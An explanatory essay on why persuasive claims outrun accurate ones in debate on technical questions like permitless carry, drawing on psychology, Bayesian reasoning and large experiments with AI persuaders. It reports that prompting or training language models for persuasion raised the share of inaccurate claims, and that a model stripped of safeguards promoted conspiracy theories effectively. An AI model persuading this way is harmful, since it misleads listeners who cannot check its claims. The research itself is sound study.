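# Why persuasive claims and accurate claims come apart in public debate on technical questions

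## Persuasiveness, accuracy and prior belief: the basic ideas

A contested technical topic is a question that has a factual answer, takes expertise to assess and divides the public. Examples include whether a gun law changed the crime rate and whether genetically modified food is safe to eat. Most people with a view on these questions have never examined the data and could not judge the analysis. They listen to people who claim to know and come to believe some of them. Psychologists, political scientists and philosophers study how this happens and how often it leads people to the right answer.

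Much of that work compares two properties of a claim, persuasiveness and accuracy. Persuasiveness is how much a claim, or the person making it, changes listeners' agreement. To measure it, researchers usually ask listeners to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 after hearing the claim, ask the same of a control group that did not hear it, and take the difference. Accuracy is whether the claim is true or, for a belief that comes in degrees, how well it matches the facts. A claim can be high in one and low in the other.

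### Two confident answers about one kind of law

Since 2013, 29 American states have passed permitless carry laws, which let gun owners carry a concealed handgun in public without a licence or a background check. Supporters call this "constitutional carry". Suppose a listener wants to know whether these laws cut violent crime.

Susan Parker of Northwestern University, in *Guns in Public*, concludes that such laws raise violent crime. Parker used monthly crime data from thousands of police agencies to compare agencies in eleven states that adopted the laws between 2015 and 2019 with agencies in states that did not. Violent crime rose by about 7 percent in the twelve months after adoption. Assaults with firearms rose by about 12 percent, while assaults with other weapons and property crimes showed no significant change. The economist John Lott concludes the opposite. In an October 2026 article,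 which Huffman (2026) quotes with approval in *Violent Crime Reduced 15% with Constitutional Carry*, Lott cites peer-reviewed research that found a fall in violent crime of more than 15 percent.

Each speaker cites published research and offers a plausible explanation. Supporters argue that armed citizens deter attackers, while opponents argue that more guns in public turn more quarrels into shootings. Both numbers could be right only if the effect varied a great deal between places or over time. Parker allows for some variation, noting that the states in the study are less urban than average, that the follow-up lasted one year, and that the effect may differ in large states such as Texas and Florida, which changed their laws later.

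To go further, the listener would have to follow an argument about method that few people outside the field can judge. Moody and Lott, in *Do Right-to-Carry Concealed Weapons Laws Still Reduce Crime?*, concede that newer studies tend to find increases in violence, but they fault those studies for leaving out available data and for their choice of which states to compare. Bondy, Cai and Donohue (2024), in *Estimating the effect of U.S. concealed carry laws on homicide*, test whether Moody and Lott's own claim of a fall in homicide survives reasonable changes to the analysis.

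They could look for a neutral source instead. RAND, a research organisation, spent ten years reviewing studies of gun laws, including "shall-issue" laws, under which the state must license any applicant who meets the set requirements. RAND's *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020) rated the evidence that these laws may increase violent crime as "limited". By 2023, RAND had raised its rating of the evidence that they increase violence to "supportive" (The Trace, 2023), the project's highest level (RAND, *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows*, 2023). The final edition of the review drew on 207 studies, but RAND (2026) still found many areas without rigorous research. Shall-issue laws also differ from permitless carry laws, and Parker notes that the few earlier studies of permitless carry found null or mixed effects. The evidence therefore leans towards Parker's side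 but does not establish the size of the effect, and someone who hears only the two speakers cannot know this.

Such a listener might follow the rule "believe what convinces you" or the rule "believe what is well supported". The two rules feel alike to the listener, because convincing claims usually seem well supported, but they can lead to different beliefs. If Lott is the more persuasive speaker, a listener who follows the first rule will conclude that permitless carry cuts crime by 15 percent, while one who follows the second will look at the balance of the research and doubt that it cuts crime at all. Well-supported claims can still be false, but a person who cannot observe the truth directly has no better guide to it than good support.

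### Why listeners take shortcuts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this predicament the novice/2-experts problem and explained why hearing both sides does not solve it. Much of what an expert says is "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot check whether it is true. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary the novice does not know, but others use plain words ("crime in the comparison states followed the same trend") and are just as hard to check. The novice is also badly placed to judge whether the evidence, if true, supports the conclusion, which is often the point on which the experts disagree. The novice is left to judge the speakers or go by how the argument sounds.

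Two dual-process theories from social psychology describe how people in general respond to a message. Both distinguish an effortful way of responding from an easy one.

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model describes two routes to persuasion. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about the arguments in a message. Listeners on the central route think the arguments through, while those on the peripheral route respond to something else, such as the speaker's expertise or attractiveness, or a pleasant association like food. The more a topic matters to people personally, the more likely they are to take the central route. Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman found this pattern in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), in which students heard a proposal for a new compulsory exam. Some were told it would begin the next year, and others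 that it would begin ten years later.

Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction. People process a message systematically when they work through its content, and heuristically when they apply a simple rule, such as that experts are usually right or that people generally agree with people they like. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, treated the choice between the two modes as a trade-off between effort and reliability. Simple rules take little effort, but people who rely on them too much will accept some claims they would have rejected on scrutiny and reject some they should have accepted. People therefore process systematically when an opinion has consequences for them, and heuristically when it does not. The two models differ in detail, but Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) stress how much they share. In both, people are persuaded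 through one mode when conditions encourage thought about the arguments, and through the other when conditions restrict it.

A heuristic cue is the surface feature to which a listener applies such a rule, for example the speaker's credentials, the speaker's confidence or the number of arguments. Using cues is reasonable because nobody has time to examine every claim they hear in a day. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) add that systematic processing requires ability as well as motivation, which matters a great deal for technical questions. A parent may care intensely about whether guns in public make a town more dangerous but still rely on cues because they can't evaluate a comparison of crime trends across states.

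The effortful route does not reliably lead to the truth either. In the exam experiment, Petty and colleagues played students either "strong" or "weak" arguments. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities, and one weak argument was that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post. The strong arguments came from a set that had mostly prompted favourable thoughts in earlier test readers, and the weak ones from a set that had mostly prompted objections, regardless of whether the arguments were true. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, concluded that "argument quality" in experiments of this kind also combined an argument's strength with its valence, meaning how desirable the things it describes are. When psychologists report that attentive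 listeners respond to good arguments, they mostly mean arguments that seem good to people.

Some cues are nonetheless much better than others. The philosopher Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments against each other, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of interest or bias, and track record. Arguments can help even a listener who cannot verify them. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never rebuts any in return, the novice has some reason to think that the first knows more. Speed and smoothness are poorer signs, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can display both without knowing the subject. Agreement can also mislead, since a guru's thousand devoted followers add no evidence by their number if they would have repeated whatever the guru said.

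### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, makes the worth of a cue or a study precise. It relates what a person believed before seeing a piece of evidence to what that person should believe afterwards. The prior belief, or prior, is how probable the person thinks the claim is beforehand. The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of the evidence: the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In terms of odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

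new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A listener thinks there is a 25 percent chance that permitless carry raises violent crime, which is odds of 1 to 3. The listener learns that a careful study found a rise. Suppose, for illustration, that a study of this quality would find a rise 60 percent of the time if the laws do raise crime, and 20 percent of the time if they do not. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. Multiplying the original odds by 3 gives new odds of 3 to 3, which is a probability of 50 percent.

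A neighbour who began at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1, should move to 12 to 1, about 92 percent. Both people have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and they still disagree. The study also moved the listener by 25 points and the neighbour by 12, so the size of the shift a message causes does not directly measure how strong its evidence is.

Suppose the listener never sees the study and only hears a confident talk show guest assert that the laws raise crime. Both sides of the gun debate have organised supporters, so a guest willing to assert this would be available, say, 95 percent of the time whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 95, or 1, so the listener's odds should not change. The guest may still move the audience by ten points. We can measure the gap between persuasiveness and evidence as the difference between how far people moved and how far the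 likelihood ratio justified. Similarly, a follower who would repeat the guru's view whether it was right or wrong supplies evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1, so hearing the view from a thousand such followers should not change the odds either.

In practice, the two figures in the ratio, 60 and 20 percent in the example, are hard to estimate. Judging how often a study would find a rise when none exists takes expertise that the listener lacks. Most people guess, and their guess about a study's quality depends partly on whether its result already seemed plausible to them.

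### Wanting to be right and wanting to be right about something in particular

The discussion so far has not assumed that listeners care which answer is true, but many do. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of several decades of psychological experiments, Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished two kinds of motive. People with an accuracy goal want the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda proposed that both goals influence which beliefs and ways of reasoning people bring to a question. Accuracy goals lead them to use the methods they consider most appropriate, and directional goals lead them to use the methods they consider most likely to give the answer they want. Psychologists now mostly use "motivated reasoning" to mean reasoning under a directional goal.

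Kunda argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They try to build a case for it that would persuade "a dispassionate observer", and they accept the conclusion only if they can build one. In this account, the bias comes from how they search their memories for evidence. Someone who wants to expect success at university will recall past successes more readily than failures, then judge fairly enough from what came to mind. Because each step seems reasonable, the person does not notice that a different wish would have brought up different memories. Facts still limit what people can believe. In one set of experiments that Kunda reviewed, psychologists led people to think that introversion was the more useful trait. Extraverts then described themselves as somewhat less extraverted, but still saw themselves as extraverts.

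On contested technical topics, people can nearly always find a defensible case for what they hope is true. A gun owner who hopes that permitless carry reduces crime can cite Lott. A gun-control supporter who hopes for the opposite can cite Parker. Neither has to invent anything or ignore an obvious fact, so both can feel objective.

Thinking harder does not reliably make judgements more accurate. Kunda found considerable evidence that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgements to others. In the experiments that varied the timing, however, this helped only when people knew they would have to do so before they saw the information. In some cases the extra effort made judgements worse, as when people gave weight to irrelevant details. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that goals can unconsciously steer slow,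 deliberate analysis as well as gut reactions.

Kunda took seriously an older objection to the idea of motivated reasoning. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people may reach a self-serving conclusion because their existing beliefs make it seem more plausible. A strong prior belief and a strong wish can lead to the same conclusion, so it takes specially designed experiments to tell them apart.

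### Facts, values and the path of a claim

Perfect data would not settle every disagreement over guns. Huffman, who welcomes Lott's figure, also writes that the constitutional right to bear arms "has no statistical threshold", so on his view the right would stand even if the crime numbers came out the other way. That is a position about values, and no study of crime rates could refute it. Whether the laws changed the rate of violent crime is a question of fact, and a person can answer it either way without giving up a view on rights. Sandman (2017), writing about how experts communicate risk, holds that their expertise gives them no special credibility on questions of values and policy, though they often claim it.

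Persuasiveness and accuracy can differ only on the factual part of a debate, because only factual claims can be accurate or inaccurate. In real arguments, questions of fact and value are mixed. Someone who cares about the right to carry a gun has a reason to hope that carrying guns reduces crime, so their values can give them a directional goal when they consider a factual question.

A factual claim passes through many people between the data and public opinion, and at each stage a less accurate claim can gain influence relative to a more accurate one. Speakers choose which claims to make, how many to make and how confidently to make them. Editors, broadcasters and social media companies affect which speakers the public hears, and how often. Listeners judge these claims partly by their prior beliefs and wishes. Many then argue for a side, which can change what they believe. The experts whom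 everyone else cites also have prior beliefs and take sides.

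## Why the number of claims persuades more than their accuracy

A speaker who is right about a technical question should have an advantage over one who is wrong. Most of the evidence supports the right answer, so good arguments for it should be easier to find. If listeners respond to good arguments, accurate claims should become more widely accepted over time, even among people who cannot check them.

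### Debate as an asymmetric weapon

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander sorts the ways of winning a dispute into symmetric and asymmetric weapons. A symmetric weapon works equally well for either side. Violence is symmetric because a punch hurts as much whoever throws it. Documentaries are symmetric too. Health officials can film the story of a smoker who got lung cancer, and tobacco companies can film the story of a man who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research they sponsored. Alexander expects both films to convince viewers if the film-makers are equally good, whatever the facts are. Rhetoric is also symmetric, since gifted speakers have used it for both good and terrible causes.

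An asymmetric weapon works better for the side that is right. Alexander's example is logical debate, because logic "when done right" can prove only what is true. Symmetric weapons work equally well for both sides, so each side wins about half the time and the wins cancel out. An asymmetric weapon may give the truth only a small advantage in any one exchange, but that advantage accumulates and, over many exchanges, decides the matter.

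Alexander accepts that this is slow. People rarely give up a view after one conversation, and he calls truth "a weak signal" that any one person reads badly. If a thousand trustworthy people pool their readings, their errors cancel, provided those errors point in different directions. If the same persuasive falsehood reaches all thousand, they will err the same way, and pooling will preserve the mistake.

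The argument also has strict conditions. Two people with opposing views must choose to talk to each other directly, with no audience keeping score. They must respect each other, accept that they might be wrong, and stick to an agreed subject. Alexander allows that these conditions may never occur in real life. In a later essay, Alexander also worried that on some issues the asymmetry might favour the wrong side.

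Most public argument about technical questions meets few of these conditions, but it is full of factual claims. A looser version of Alexander's idea would be that arguments built on factual claims persuade better when the claims are true. Researchers long could not test this at scale, because someone had to count and check every claim in many conversations. Now a chatbot can hold tens of thousands of conversations under instructions that researchers vary, and software can check what it wrote.

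### Counting the claims in 91,000 conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, published in *Science* in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. It consisted of three online experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), and then rated the stance again. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade them to agree with the stance. The 707 stances covered subjects such as health care, immigration and taxation, and were balanced between left-leaning and right-leaning positions. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

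The researchers used 19 models and eight prompts. One, the plain prompt, told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, draw the listener out at length before arguing, or present a lot of facts and evidence. The prompt to present facts and evidence worked best, moving listeners by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain prompt. Appealing to moral values and drawing the listener out did worse than the plain prompt. Giving the model personal details about the listener added less than half a point.

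Hackenburg and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract every checkable claim from the models' messages, a total of 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate, a lenient threshold that lets some half-truths through. To check the software, two professional fact-checkers reviewed a sample of 198 messages. Their claim counts correlated with the software's at 0.87 and their accuracy ratings at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

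Prompts that produced more claims also persuaded more. On average, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points in persuasive effect (95 percent confidence interval, 0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all combinations of model, training and prompt. It accounted for 75 percent among models whose developers had done the final training themselves, such as GPT-4o.

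### Persuasion up, accuracy down

The models' claims were mostly accurate, with 81 percent scoring above 50 across all the conversations. But the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

The information prompt is the clearest case. With it, 62 percent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other prompts. The accuracy of the larger GPT-4.5 fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 similarly made the model 3.5 points more persuasive while lowering its share of accurate claims by about 12.5 percentage points.

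The researchers also trained for persuasion directly. At each turn, the model drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would persuade best. For the open-source models, this selection raised persuasion by 2.3 points and added about one claim per conversation. It also cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, even though the researchers never asked the second model to favour false claims. Another training method, which taught models to imitate past conversations that had persuaded well, raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but did not significantly increase persuasion.

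Hackenburg and colleagues then looked at the conversations that combined the most persuasive settings of every kind. These moved listeners by 15.9 points on average. They averaged 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6 in the average conversation, and 30 percent of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent overall.

Two results suggest that inaccuracy was a by-product of making many claims, not a source of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its estimated persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than that of the same model with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is limited evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also compared all the conditions in their three experiments while holding the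 total number of claims fixed. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the experiments.

### Ten careful claims against twenty-five loose ones

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the other prompts. For a rough calculation, 25 and 10 give the smallest gap consistent with these figures. The accuracy figures are averages over conversations, so the counts are approximate.

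| | Other prompts | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per conversation | 10 | 25 |
| Share accurate | 78% | 62% |
| Accurate claims | 7.8 | 15.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 2.2 | 9.5 |

With the information prompt, the listener hears 15 more claims. At 0.30 points of agreement per claim, the extra claims predict a 4.5-point increase. The listener also hears more than four times as many false claims.

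Suppose instead that listeners could tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that each inaccurate claim counted against the speaker as much as an accurate one counted in the speaker's favor. The conversation with 10 claims would then score 5.6 and the one with 25 claims would score 6.0, so adding 15 claims of this quality would gain the speaker almost nothing. Adding them helps only because listeners do not hold the inaccurate ones against the speaker.

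The figure of 0.30 is a correlation across conditions, not the effect of adding one claim to a conversation. The researchers assigned prompts at random, so differences in persuasion between prompts are effects of the prompts, but the number of claims was not randomized. A prompt that asks for evidence also changes a message's tone, structure and length, any of which might affect persuasion. With only eight prompts to compare, the correlation between claims and persuasion is uncertain and could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. The relationship may also flatten out by 25 claims, which is far above the average of 5.6 per conversation.

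### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

The relationship could be specific to chatbots, which produce text faster than any person can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) therefore gave newer AI models and human persuaders the same task in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, persuaders argued for one of ten British policy stances, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Nobody told the listeners whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

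The human persuaders were well prepared. One group was made up of the best performers from a tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the stances they expected to argue best and had about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. Top performers in these groups could win prizes of up to £1,000.

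| Persuaders | Number of people | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | 13.9 |

Across 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of checkable claims explained 89 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect. The figure was 89 percent among the human conditions alone and 90 percent among the AI conditions alone. These percentages describe differences between group averages, not why one listener changed their mind and another did not. When the researchers entered the number of claims and the number of words into the same model, claims were the stronger predictor, so the pattern does not come from length alone.

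When the researchers counted only the accurate claims, the share of variation explained fell to 75 percent. If listeners had discounted false claims, leaving them out of the count should have improved the prediction. With 13 data points, the estimate of the drop is imprecise, but Alexander's argument implies that the share should have risen.

Listeners' ratings support the same conclusion. After each conversation, they rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between that rating and the actual share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, so the share of inaccurate claims explained about a quarter of one percent of the variation in the rating. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

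One experiment came closer to a causal test by limiting the AI to the debaters' pace, with messages of about 50 words and a delay of about a minute and a half. The AI's average number of claims fell from 37 to 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned dropped by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation dropped by only about half as much. The limit also changed the speed and length of the messages, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of claims. If the drop in claims caused the entire drop in persuasion, each of the 25 lost claims was worth about 0.17 points, well below the 0.30 in the earlier experiments. Each additional claim probably adds less persuasion as the number of claims grows.

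The slowed AI was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters, even though it made 12 claims per conversation and they typically made fewer than five. Coaching had raised the debaters' output by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies that total. Good debaters evidently do something else that makes up for making fewer claims.

The data do not show why a longer list of claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. Listeners may also use the number of arguments as a shortcut, assuming that anyone with so much to say must have a strong case. Only this last explanation implies that people ignore the content.

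The effects had mostly faded when the researchers went back to 2,782 of the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 2025 experiments had found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after one month. The fourth experiment of 2026 measured behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

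### When one side is wrong

The experiments on policy stances on taxation or immigration can show whether listeners favour accurate claims. Showing whether the side that is right wins more often would require questions with a right answer, because a policy stance is not true or false as a whole.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue either for or against it. A fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false, so the AI was nearly always right when it argued against them. In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed the safeguards. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points, a difference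 that was not statistically significant. A second experiment, using GPT-4o with its safeguards in place, gave much the same result. Participants also rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it was promoting the conspiracy theory.

In a third experiment, the researchers instructed the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. The share of clearly false claims in the conversations promoting conspiracy theories fell to about 6 percent, from 23 percent in the second experiment. The gain in belief from those conversations fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while the conversations against the theories worked about as well as before. The AI was now much more persuasive when arguing against the theories than for them because of the rule about what it could say, not because listeners had become better at spotting falsehoods. Alexander's claim about logic depends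 on a similar rule, since logic proves only true things when the people using it start from true premises and make no invalid steps.

This result probably differs from that of the 2025 experiment, in which fabrication did not make a model more persuasive, because the topics were different. Someone arguing for or against a tax policy can find plenty of true facts that help, so invented ones add little. Someone arguing that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, as one participant suspected, has few true facts to use and so gains more from false ones.

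Truth still had some advantages. When the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, 16 percent of participants moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent when it argued for the theory. Arguing against a theory also had a large effect on the social media posts that participants drafted afterwards, while arguing for one had little. False beliefs were also easy to correct, and when a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, belief fell below its starting level.

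In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions about physics, probability and logic with undisputed answers. In their first experiment, 123 students answered the questions and then discussed some of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. On the final question, the AI always disagreed with the student. It persuaded the student 82 percent of the time when its answer was false and 76 percent when it was true, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students' accuracy on that question was 51 percent before the discussion and 47 percent after. Across four experiments, arguing for the true answer helped the persuader only when listeners were already very confident in their own answer.

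Feedback changed how much people trusted the AI. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without feedback, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded people 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the one that had always been right. Listeners to a public debate about gun laws or food safety are like the participants without feedback, because no one tells them afterward which speaker was right.

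### How little accuracy earns a persuader

These experiments support the narrow conclusion that accuracy does not make a speaker less persuasive but hardly helps either. With the number of claims held fixed, false claims were no more persuasive than true ones. A speaker who wants agreement therefore has a reason to make more claims and little reason to check them, and checking takes time that could go into making more.

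If a speaker would take the same side whether or not it was right, as with some talk show guests, the fact that they take it is no evidence for it. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the AI tried to persuade in 97 percent of conversations when told to promote a theory and in 98 percent when told to refute one, so only the content of its claims could count as evidence.

Most of the claims in these conversations were accurate, which is a fair point in defense of factual argument. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), another persuasion experiment, 95.7 percent of 12,681 AI claims scored above 50 for accuracy. People who believe everything such a system tells them will mostly acquire true beliefs, and they might do worse with the advocates they would otherwise have heard. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) also note that political advocacy is often already selective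 or misleading. In their experiments, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

Accurate claims can still leave a false impression. Tobacco companies once paid for sound research into causes of disease other than smoking, to draw attention away from smoking. A checker who rated each finding separately would have judged it accurate. Even when instructed to be truthful, the AI that promoted conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 4.6 points, with few clearly false claims.

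The results can also be read as good news for anyone who feared that facts do not matter, because people responded more to what looked like evidence than to stories or moral appeals. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that AI conversations stopped reducing conspiracy beliefs when the AI had to persuade without presenting counterevidence. The kind of claim seems to matter as well. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared ordinary AI conversations about conspiracy beliefs with "No Facts" conversations. The ordinary ones averaged 26.2 claims, of which 12.5 were specific and empirical, while the "No Facts" ones averaged 7.1 claims, of which only 0.7 were. So listeners respond to information, or at least to its appearance, which helps inaccurate speakers as well as accurate ones.

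Alexander could object that none of these conversations was a debate in his essay's sense. They were two-way and had no audience, but one party had come only to win, and Alexander already counts that kind of persuasion as symmetric. The objection is sound, but it implies that the asymmetric weapon is rare and that listeners find it hard to recognise, since they barely noticed when a fluent, fact-filled argument was inaccurate.

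Public debate also differs from a paid survey. Participants in the 2026 experiments had agreed to take part and stayed for a median of 14 minutes, whereas someone scrolling past an argument about gun laws may give it a few seconds. Repetition and a speaker's confidence also influence which claims people believe outside the laboratory. Most importantly, the persuaders in these experiments had no opponent. In a real dispute someone may answer the false claims, and the corrections in Costello and colleagues' experiments suggest that a good answer works. Some researchers have two AI systems argue before a human judge to see how much an opponent helps. But answering takes time. If a speaker makes 25 claims, nine or ten of them false, an opponent with the same speaking time has to choose between rebutting them and making their own case.

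## How confidence, repetition and media coverage favour some claims

Speakers who fit in more claims gain an advantage that has little to do with being right. Listeners also tend to favour speakers who sound confident and claims they have heard before. They can only judge the claims that reach them, which depends on what editors broadcast and what other people share. All of these influences select claims before anyone weighs the evidence. Selection unrelated to accuracy helps true and false claims about equally often over many disputes, but selection that favours false claims leaves the public worse informed than a random selection would.

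### Why confident speakers persuade

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated, so about 70 percent of the stocks this adviser called 70 percent likely to rise did rise. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed. Price and Stone concluded that people use a "confidence heuristic", assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

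It is often reasonable to assume that confident people know more. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 28 pairs of students who had to pick a suspect from nine photographs. One member of each pair had a police-style composite picture that closely resembled the suspect, and the other had a picture that resembled nobody in particular. They could talk but could not show each other their pictures, and their pay depended on both partners' choices. Those with better evidence were more confident, and their confidence helped them persuade their partners. Pulford and colleagues limit the rule to people with common interests. A used-car dealer may know far more than the customer, but the customer has good reason to discount the dealer's confident promise that a car will last five more years. Advocates in a public debate, like the dealer, often have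 different interests from their listeners, who may not notice this.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested how an adviser's confidence affects people when it is unrelated to accuracy. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs, saw an adviser's estimate and could then revise their guess, with prizes for accuracy. Confident advisers were 95 percent sure on average, and unsure ones 30 percent. Some advisers of each kind were right five times in a row, and others were wrong five times in a row. In the second study, with 377 participants, one group learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, and another did not. The table shows how far participants moved toward the adviser's estimate, as an average share of the distance between it and their own guess.

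| | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser | Accurate adviser | Inaccurate adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free feedback | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| No feedback | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Without feedback, people followed the confident advisers, and accurate advisers were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones. With feedback, accurate advisers were more persuasive, and confidence had no significant effect.

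A third group could buy feedback for one of the lottery tickets that gave them a chance at the prize, but did so only 22 percent of the time. Participants checked confident advisers less often. Of those with a confident adviser, 35 percent bought feedback at least once, compared with 53 percent of those with an unsure one.

Speakers who turn out to be wrong are less credible if they were confident. In Sah and colleagues' first study, which gave everyone feedback, participants rated the credibility of confident but inaccurate advisers at 2.2 out of 5, and of unsure and inaccurate ones at 2.8. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found the same with witnesses to a car accident. As the British Psychological Society describes it, people at first believed the confident witness more, but found the unconfident one more credible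 after learning that both had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day. Follow-up experiments by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, led to the conclusion that credibility depends on whether speakers "were justified in believing what they believed".

Confident advisers keep their advantage even when people get regular feedback. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers and the right answer after every attempt. An adviser's average confidence should not matter once people know how often the adviser is right, because some advisers tend to give higher confidence ratings than others. In the first experiment, however, a gap in average confidence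 between adviser and participant affected how far people followed the advice about as much as an equal gap in accuracy did. People still gave average confidence too much weight in the second experiment, when the researchers told them each adviser's accuracy and average confidence in advance.

Listeners are most open to a confident speaker when they are unsure themselves, as most people are on technical questions. Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026), in *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, had Americans estimate the number of animals in a picture, then showed them another participant's estimate and confidence. Participants with little confidence in their own estimate moved 12 percentage points further towards a confident peer's figure than towards an unsure peer's. For participants who were confident in their own estimate, the difference was 5 points.

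When listeners get no feedback on advisers' accuracy, accurate and inaccurate advisers persuade equally well, so relying on confidence neither favours nor disfavours accurate claims. Two things could make it favour inaccurate ones. People check confident speakers less, so an overconfident speaker may not lose credibility for a mistake. And where the evidence is uncertain, as it is on permitless carry, a speaker who describes it accurately has to sound less sure than one who does not.

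### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

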